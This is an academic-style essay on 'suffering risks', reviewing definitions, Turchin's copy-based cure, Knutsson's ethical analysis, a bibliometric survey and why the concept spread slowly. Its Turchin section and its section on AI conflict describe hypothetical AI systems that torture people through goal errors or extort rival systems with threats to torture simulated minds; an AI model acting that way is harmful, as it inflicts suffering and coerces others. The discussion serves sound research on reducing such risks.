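The definition that most readily includes suffering comes from *Life-Suspending Technologies, Cryonics, and Catastrophic Risks* (Sauchelli 2024), a paper on cryonics, the preservation of a body, or part of one, at very low temperatures in the hope of reviving the person later. Sauchelli grades disasters by scope, magnitude and duration, with the intensity of suffering as an example of magnitude. A risk is catastrophic if all three are substantial, as in the 2010 Haiti earthquake, and existential if they approach the upper limit. Sauchelli's examples of existential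 outcomes are extinction and a permanent barrier to human thriving, but a galaxy of beings in lasting agony would also score at or near the maximum on all three dimensions. So would the victims in a mostly happy galaxy, since Sauchelli does not subtract other people's happiness from the score. The definition therefore covers suffering risks without a special term, though it sets no exact threshold.

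Sauchelli argues that cryonics could reduce such risks. People who care only about their own generation would have a selfish reason to protect the future if they expected to wake up in it. Suffering risks complicate this argument. Turchin mentions people who would rather stop existing now than live long enough to run even a small risk of infinite torture. They would refuse cryonics, so they would not gain this reason to protect the future. Those who chose it would have more reason to prevent a hellscape than to prevent extinction, since extinction would only leave them dead.

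### Turchin's cure

Turchin cites Sotala and Gloor's 2017 paper and Torres's article as evidence that the scientific literature has begun to explore suffering risks, but he uses the term more narrowly. He fears an AI system that tortures people, perhaps forever, because of a mistake in its goals or to extort concessions from other AI systems. He excludes systems that are merely indifferent to humans because he thinks they would kill people without deliberately making them suffer. In the 2017 paper, indifference is one of the main dangers.

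Turchin aims to show that suffering risks are curable in theory. In his thought experiment, an evil AI is torturing a man. In another part of reality, a benevolent AI creates 1,000 copies of him as he would be a moment later if the pain stopped. Turchin assumes that a person's next moment is any moment that contains the memory of the current one, even if nothing causally connects the two. The man then has 1,001 possible next moments and is free in 1,000 of them, so he should be about 99.9 per cent confident of escape. The evil AI continues to torture the remaining version, and the benevolent AI repeats the procedure for him.

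Turchin lists several disputed assumptions that the scheme requires: everything possible exists somewhere, evil superintelligences are very rare, and a copy is as good as the original. He thinks a victim could give the scheme a 10 to 50 per cent chance of working.

Even if all the assumptions are true, the procedure does not cure suffering risks in the sense of the 2017 definition, because the total amount of suffering stays the same. The evil AI produces as many moments of torture as before, and the benevolent AI adds happy moments elsewhere, which changes what each victim should expect to experience next. A classical utilitarian might welcome the extra happiness, but under lexical threshold negative utilitarianism (LTNU) it could not make up for a life of torture. The scheme therefore gives little support to Turchin's conclusion that the possibility of suffering risks should not stop progress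 in AI.

Turchin adds that if a copy is not the original, an evil AI cannot bring anyone back from the dead, so death protects us from it. This argument may reassure people alive today, but it does not apply to minds that an AI creates from scratch, who are the victims in most of the literature on suffering risks.

### Knutsson's comparison of disasters

Knutsson (2025), in *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters*, compares suffering risks with other dangers much more systematically. He is at Stockholm University and the Center for Reducing Suffering, so this is insider work, although it appeared in the *Journal of Ethics and Emerging Technologies*. He considers four purported disasters: personal disasters, such as a serious illness or bereavement; the absence of happy lives that could have existed; extinction; and astronomical suffering. He uses "purported" because calling something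 a disaster already judges it to be very bad.

Like Baumann, Knutsson uses the 2017 definition of suffering risks, and he explicitly includes mixed futures. To the usual list of causes, such as conflict and malevolent leaders, he adds the ability to create vast numbers of new beings and the influence of certain ideas. The philosopher John Leslie had listed negative utilitarianism among his "risks from philosophy", doctrines that might make extinction more likely. Knutsson doubts that negative utilitarianism is an important cause of suffering risks. His own candidates include the belief that adding happy lives is important even if it means more extreme suffering. He stresses that people shouldn't silence an idea because it might be dangerous.

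Knutsson's moral argument comes from the ethics of risk, a field that asks when one person may expose another to danger. Most people would approve of driving fast to get an injured stranger to hospital and spare them chronic pain, even though it slightly endangers pedestrians. Driving the same way only to heighten a passenger's pleasure would be wrong. Knutsson calls this pleasure a pure benefit, one that doesn't reduce anything bad. He argues that imposing a risk is especially hard to justify if the possible harm is great, the victim has not consented, and somebody else receives a pure benefit.

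Efforts to fill the universe with happy lives have all these features. The happy people in a good future and the tortured people in a bad one would almost certainly be different individuals, because the two histories diverge so much. The victims would therefore never have had a chance at the happiness that others took the risk to create. Knutsson also does not think that anything bad happens if the happy lives never come about. In his view, a lifeless planet is not a disaster, even if it stays lifeless.

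He then considers three reasons why extinction might be bad. If it is bad because people die or suffer, it consists of many personal disasters, and ten billion deaths differ from ten million only in quantity. If it is bad because happy people will never exist, the argument about the lifeless planet applies. The third possibility is that a species, culture or civilisation has value for its own sake. He doubts this, and thinks anyone who believes it must still weigh that value against the extreme suffering of individuals.

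Astronomical suffering is an unimaginably large collection of personal disasters. Preventing it does not put anyone at risk for the sake of a pure benefit, so Knutsson expects critics to object mainly that something else is more urgent. They might say, for example, that compassion requires us to help people who are suffering now. He replies that some measures serve both aims. Helping the victims of a war of aggression defend themselves relieves present misery and may deter later wars that could lead to astronomical suffering. He also recommends moral improvement, meaning more compassion, fairness and caution, and a contentment that reduces the urge to create ever more beings.

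On Knutsson's analysis, astronomical suffering is still a disaster, but it consists of personal disasters, and "astronomical" describes only how many there are. He does not count lost potential as a disaster at all, so existential risk loses the feature that Bostrom, Ord and Greaves thought made it special. Suffering risks then cannot be the worst class of existential risk, because existential risk is no longer a distinct kind of harm.

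Readers who reject his doubts about positive value can still accept his practical conclusion that measures to prevent extinction should generally be limited to those that don't increase personal disasters or suffering risks. This is stricter than it sounds, because preventing extinction leaves more futures in which someone could cause astronomical suffering. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance of extinction, and a 1 per cent chance of astronomical suffering if humanity survives. The overall chance of astronomical suffering is 0.8 per cent, and halving the risk of extinction raises it to 0.9 per cent. To keep it at 0.8 per cent, the same measure would also have to cut the 1 per cent chance by a ninth. Preventing an asteroid impact would fail this test, while making AI safer might pass, especially if the AI would otherwise have replaced humanity with suffering minds.

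The strictness comes from treating someone who keeps humanity alive as imposing a risk on everyone born later. But someone who deflects an asteroid doesn't torture anybody, and if a tyrant tortures people a thousand years later, most of us would blame the tyrant. Knutsson himself finds it a stretch to say that someone who decides not to have a child imposes on others the risks that child would have reduced. He could be equally lenient about the remote consequences of saving lives.

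Most people would also deflect the asteroid to save those now alive, and preventing their deaths is not a pure benefit. Knutsson answers that a group acts selfishly if it secures its own survival at the risk of harm to future beings, and compares this to risking someone else's life to make a fortune. The comparison is unfair to people who only want to go on living and would be just as willing to deflect an asteroid from someone else's planet.

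## How far has the concept spread beyond the people who introduced it, and what helped or hindered it?

Knutsson belongs to the community that introduced the concept, so his article is evidence that a journal will publish work on suffering risks, but not that anyone outside that community has taken up the idea. The broadest evidence on whether outsiders have done so comes from a survey of research on global catastrophic and existential risk, a neighbouring field.

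### A survey of 3,437 documents

Jehn, Engler and colleagues (2025), in *The state of global catastrophic risk research*, searched OpenAlex, a free catalogue of scholarly works, in July 2024 and found 3,437 documents containing "global catastrophic risk" or "existential risk". They sorted these by subject using bibliographic coupling, which treats two documents as similar if they cite the same sources. A shared source counts for less if many documents in the collection cite it, so a source cited by five documents adds a fifth of a point to the link between two of them, while one cited by 500 adds a five-hundredth.

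Jehn and colleagues dropped documents with hardly any links to the rest, very small groups, and groups on unrelated subjects such as patients' illnesses. The remaining 1,105 documents fall into ten clusters, including AI, climate change, pandemics, food security and the foundations of the field. None is about suffering risks. Sotala and Gloor's paper appears in the AI cluster as one of four examples of work on a particular danger.

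Jehn and colleagues define a suffering risk as "the risk that most people survive but experience a great deal of suffering". This definition does not require the suffering to be astronomical in scale, and it leaves out sufferers who aren't human. By this definition, a worldwide epidemic of chronic pain would be a suffering risk, but an AI system that killed everyone and then ran 10^25 suffering minds would not.

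The lack of a cluster is weaker evidence than it looks. Nuclear war has no cluster either, because researchers were studying it long before anyone spoke of existential risk, and they rarely cite work on existential risk. Bibliographic coupling would also tend to split up work on suffering risks, since Torres drew on scholars of international relations while philosophers of consciousness mostly cite one another. Two articles that relied on Tomasik's web essays might look unrelated, because scholarly catalogues mostly leave out such essays.

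It is more surprising that the survey's passage on space settlement omits the dispute between Torres and Ćirković. Both wrote in *Futures*, which Jehn and colleagues consider the closest thing the field has to its own journal, and Ćirković is among the field's most prolific authors. The search method may explain the omission. The title of Torres's article contains "suffering risks" and "maxipok" but neither of the two search terms, and OpenAlex can miss an article if it has no full text to search. A survey of existential risk can therefore undercount work on suffering risks.

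### The peer-reviewed works

The table covers thirteen works, twelve journal articles and one chapter in an edited book. They come from web searches for the term and related phrases, and from references in the works found that way. "None known" means no known joint work with members of the originating community and no known post at either centre.

| Work | Year | Venue | Field | Link to the originating community | Uptake |
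|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sotala and Gloor | 2017 | *Informatica* | Computing | Insiders | Introduced the term to journals |
| Torres | 2018 | *Futures* | Futures studies | Joint article with Sotala in 2019 | Use |
| Ćirković | 2019 | *Futures* | Futures studies | None known | Challenge to Torres's argument |
| Umbrello and Sorgner | 2019 | *Philosophies* | Philosophy of AI | None known | Mention |
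| Kovic | 2021 | *Futures* | Futures studies | None known | Use |
| Metzinger | 2021 | *Journal of Artificial Intelligence and Consciousness* | Philosophy of mind | Joint policy paper with Althaus and Gloor in 2015 | Parallel work |
| Saad and Bradley | 2022 | *Inquiry* | Philosophy | None known | Parallel work |
| Gottlieb | 2022 | *Space Policy* | Space policy | None known | Mention |
| Gottlieb | 2023 | *Interstellar Travel* (book) | Philosophy | None known | Use |
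| Dung | 2023 | *Inquiry* | Philosophy | None known | Parallel work |
| Mogensen | 2024 | *The Journal of Philosophy* | Population ethics | Joint article with Althaus in 2021 | Parallel work |
| Knutsson | 2025 | *Journal of Ethics and Emerging Technologies* | Ethics | Insider | Use |
| Jehn and colleagues | 2025 | *Earth System Dynamics* | Survey of risk research | None known | Mention |

The sample is a minimum because it leaves out preprints and working papers, such as the position paper by Fernandez and colleagues and Pummer's defence of the Asymmetry. It probably also misses non-English work and articles that use the term only in passing. Some writing on how to give AI systems good values, for instance, cites Sotala and Gloor in an opening list of dangers. Book chapters are easy to overlook too. *Crossref Citations*, a list of citing works on Cambridge University Press's website, identifies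 Gottlieb's 2023 chapter only by the title of the book, so a search of that list for "suffering" would miss it.

People other than those who introduced the concept of suffering risks wrote eleven of the thirteen works. Four of the eleven are parallel work that doesn't use the term. The other seven do use it, and they come from six authors or teams over eight years. Only three of the seven build an argument on the concept, and all three are about settling space, whereas the 2017 paper was mainly about superintelligence.

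Citation totals would combine all these kinds of uptake. The record for Sotala and Gloor's paper on PhilArchive, an open archive of philosophy papers, has no citation total. An undated copy of that record lists 723 downloads since January 2018, including 110 in the latest six months. People were still finding the paper when the copy was made, though a download is weaker evidence of interest than even a passing mention.

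### Research on conflict between AI systems

A search for "suffering risks" would miss some of the community's influence. Sotala and Gloor had recommended using economics and game theory to study extortion, and the Center on Long-Term Risk later built a research agenda around cooperation and conflict between advanced AI systems. Effective Thesis, which coaches students in choosing a thesis topic, quotes the Center's account of this agenda. The quoted account describes the ultimate aim as "reducing risks of conflict among TAI-enabled actors" (TAI stands for transformative AI) and does not mention suffering.

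In a simple game that illustrates the research, two AI systems bargain on behalf of rival states over something worth 100. Each can ask for half or irrevocably commit to demanding 70.

| | The other asks for half | The other commits to 70 |
|---|---|---|
| **Ask for half** | 50 | 30 |
| **Commit to 70** | 70 | −100 |

Each number is the payoff to the system choosing the row. If both commit, neither can back down and a conflict follows. Let p be the chance that the other system commits. Committing yields 70 − 170p on average and asking for half yields 50 − 20p, so committing is better whenever p is below 2/15, or about 13 per cent. If both systems independently commit at that rate, they will fight in about 1.8 per cent of their encounters. Over a hundred encounters, the chance of at least one conflict is about 83 per cent, even though neither side wanted one.

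It would help if the systems could see each other's commitments, because a system that knows the other has already committed will settle for 30 to avoid −100. But each system would then have a reason to commit first. The Center has related questions for psychologists about when people come to believe an AI system's commitments and how they then behave.

The mathematics is the same whether a payoff of −100 stands for lost money, dead soldiers or a carried-out threat to torture simulated minds, so a computer scientist can work on the problem without having heard of suffering risks. Jesse Clifton, who wrote the agenda, tried to choose topics that matter especially to people worried about suffering risks but are also valuable to others in AI safety. For example, someone who isn't concerned about factory farms on other planets can still want AI systems not to go to war.

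Unlike parallel work, this research may owe something to the community even when the researchers never learn why the community wanted the question answered, which makes it hard to count. One example is cooperative AI, the study of how AI systems can avoid harming one another or people through their interactions. 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organisation in the effective altruism movement, includes it in its profile of suffering risks, but cautions that only some of the work in such related areas is likely to be among the best ways of reducing these risks. Counting all of cooperative AI as uptake would credit the community with much work that would have happened without it.

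### Is the uptake substantial or slight?

The concept has arguably spread widely for such a small community, and further than most academic coinages. 80,000 Hours estimates that fewer than 50 people worldwide work explicitly on reducing suffering risks. Within eight years of appearing in a Slovenian computing journal, the concept had reached journals of futures studies, space policy, philosophy and Earth science. It was at the centre of a dispute in *Futures*, where even Ćirković, who thought Torres largely wrong, accepted that the concern belongs in any strategic discussion of humanity's future in space. The Global Priorities Institute cited the 2017 paper in its agenda, and Grey and Segerie included suffering risks in a textbook on AI safety. The research on conflict, and perhaps Metzinger's moratorium, also came out of the community without using the term.

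On the other side, outsiders have produced only about one peer-reviewed work a year that uses the term, while the wider literature on catastrophic and existential risk grew from around 10 documents a year in 2010 to more than 150 in 2023, according to Jehn and colleagues. The few outsiders who adopted the term also changed its meaning. Umbrello and Sorgner's argument does not depend on the scale of the suffering, Gottlieb's definition requires lives to be vastly worse than they would otherwise have been, and the survey's definition covers only human survivors. None of the outside works in the table develops the 2017 paper's most distinctive ideas, such as the near miss in AI alignment and the fallback goal.

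The second argument is stronger. Much of the evidence for the first, including the agenda's question about large-scale future suffering and Metzinger's proposed ban, would be the same if the concept had never existed. Ćirković's concession does support the first argument, but he was replying to an article with the term in its title.

### How the idea travelled

Personal contact explains part of the spread. Baum and colleagues' 2019 article on the trajectories of civilisation appears on the Center on Long-Term Risk's publication list because Sotala was a co-author. At least five of the other co-authors had some connection with the concept, including Yampolskiy and Maas, who guest-edited the *Informatica* issue, and Torres, who may have learned of the idea from these colleagues.

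The Future of Life Institute helped spread the concept when its staff put the editor of *Informatica* in touch with Yampolskiy, and again when it interviewed Sotala about the paper. Reviewers may have spread it further, but they can't be traced because they were anonymous.

Journals did more to spread the concept. Apart from Torres, the outsiders who used the term have no known link to the community and seem to have found it by reading. Umbrello and Sorgner cited Althaus and Gloor's essay and the 2017 paper. Ćirković was replying to Torres, and Gottlieb discussed both Torres and Kovic. One article in a journal that people in the field already read started most of the debate on space settlement.

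The community's advice to newcomers made less use of this route. Effective Thesis published its introduction to suffering risks in June 2023, with thanks to Anthony DiGiovanni of the Center on Long-Term Risk and Winston Oswald-Drummond of the Center for Reducing Suffering. The introduction suggests research questions in six disciplines, from computer science to sociology, nearly all taken from the two centres, and refers students to the centres for help choosing one. Its reading list of seven papers and posts and four books includes neither Sotala and Gloor's article nor any outside work in the table.

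The further reading in the 80,000 Hours profile also omits the 2017 article, and Grey and Segerie cite only texts from the community's websites. A student who followed these lists would read Tomasik, Baumann and Vinding and probably cite them, which would not make the peer-reviewed work more visible. Effective Thesis offers coaching and a database of funding for doctoral students, and the Center on Long-Term Risk makes grants. Both may yet produce academics who work on the subject, but no article in the table is known to have come from either.

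### What held it back

The table lists only published works, so it doesn't show who considered writing about suffering risks and decided against it. It can therefore weaken an explanation more easily than confirm one.

The concept's association with negative utilitarianism, which seems to imply that extinction would be welcome, probably did not put philosophers off, since *The Journal of Philosophy* printed a derivation of LTNU, which faces the same objection. Outsiders also did not have to share the community's ethics to use the concept. Kovic argued from a weak form of negative utilitarianism, but Gottlieb thinks we should colonise space. The association may have mattered more among AI researchers, where Clifton had reason to choose topics with broad appeal, and among the effective altruists who decide where money goes.

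Advisers at 80,000 Hours say they don't know how likely suffering risks are, and that this depends largely on the definition, of which they have seen several. They think the future could easily contain vastly more suffering than Earth has seen, especially if there are many more individuals. But they guess that outcomes worse than extinction are very unlikely, much less likely than extinction itself, which is part of the reason they concentrate on extinction. One organisation can thus regard suffering risks as quite plausible or very unlikely, depending on the threshold, so anyone who wants to produce a better estimate has to settle the definition first.

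The lack of probability estimates is a less convincing explanation of what academics do. Many of the published estimates for existential risk were shaky, and Jehn and colleagues cite critics who argue that researchers in the field often rely on flawed methods of estimating probabilities, but the field grew anyway. Torres and Kovic, both listed in the table, published without giving a probability, although its absence was among Danaher's main objections to Torres.

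Rival terms account for some of the gap. *The Moral Consideration of Artificial Entities*, a literature review by Harris and Anthis (2021), lists a dozen alternatives to "robot" that scholars use, from "artificial beings" to "automata". Writers disagree on what to call the entities that might suffer, so it is unsurprising that they also have several names for the danger. Fernandez and colleagues, for example, share Umbrello and Sorgner's suspicion that suffering may not require consciousness, but they call the danger "AI suffering". Some writers also trace the concern to other people. *Sims and Vulnerability*, an article on copying human minds into computers, credits the worry about artificial suffering "on an enormous scale" to three philosophers, Sander Beckers, Thomas Metzinger and John Basl.

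If Metzinger, Dung, and Saad and Bradley had all written "suffering risk", ten outside works would use the term instead of seven, which is noticeably more but still few. The term would not have suited Metzinger, whose proposed ban applies to the first conscious machine. "Existential risk" spread widely even though it also had competitors, including "polycrisis" and "global systemic risk".

The community's choice of outlets probably mattered more. A few weeks after the *Informatica* issue came out, Gloor posted an essay on the EA Forum about priorities for people who mainly want to avoid the worst futures. Althaus posted his 2018 essay on population ethics there too. The Center on Long-Term Risk's publication list for 2018 and 2019 also includes its researchers' posts on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, two other discussion sites. Insiders wrote only two of the works in the table, eight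 years apart. Jehn and colleagues think that research on forums is "essentially lost to everyone outside of these niche communities" and would like to see more of it in journals or on preprint servers.

They also describe a group that took the other course, studying how to feed people after a global catastrophe. This research first appears in their data in 2015, and most of what followed over the next ten years connects back to two works from that year. A small group wrote most of it, many of them at the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters, a charity where Jehn himself works. Because the group kept publishing in journals and citing one another's papers, its subject became one of the ten clusters within a decade, so a small community outside the universities can evidently establish a research subject this way.

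The food researchers managed with few university jobs, so a shortage of them can't be the whole explanation. But a university job changes what people have reason to write. A lecturer needs journal articles to keep the job, while an employee of a ten-person research group can quickly reach the colleagues who matter most by posting on a forum. Knutsson, the only other insider in the table, is also at Stockholm University.

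Dependence on a few funders is the hardest explanation to test, because money affects how many people a centre can employ more than it affects what journals accept. None of the outsiders who used the term worked for either centre, and Kovic was an independent researcher, so their articles didn't depend on the centres' budgets. Dependence on a few institutions is easier to see. Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, where Bostrom worked, has dissolved, and the Global Priorities Institute, where Mogensen derived LTNU, closed in 2025. These closures came too late to explain why few outsiders took up the concept in the years after 2017, but they leave fewer places where a philosopher could be paid to work on it.
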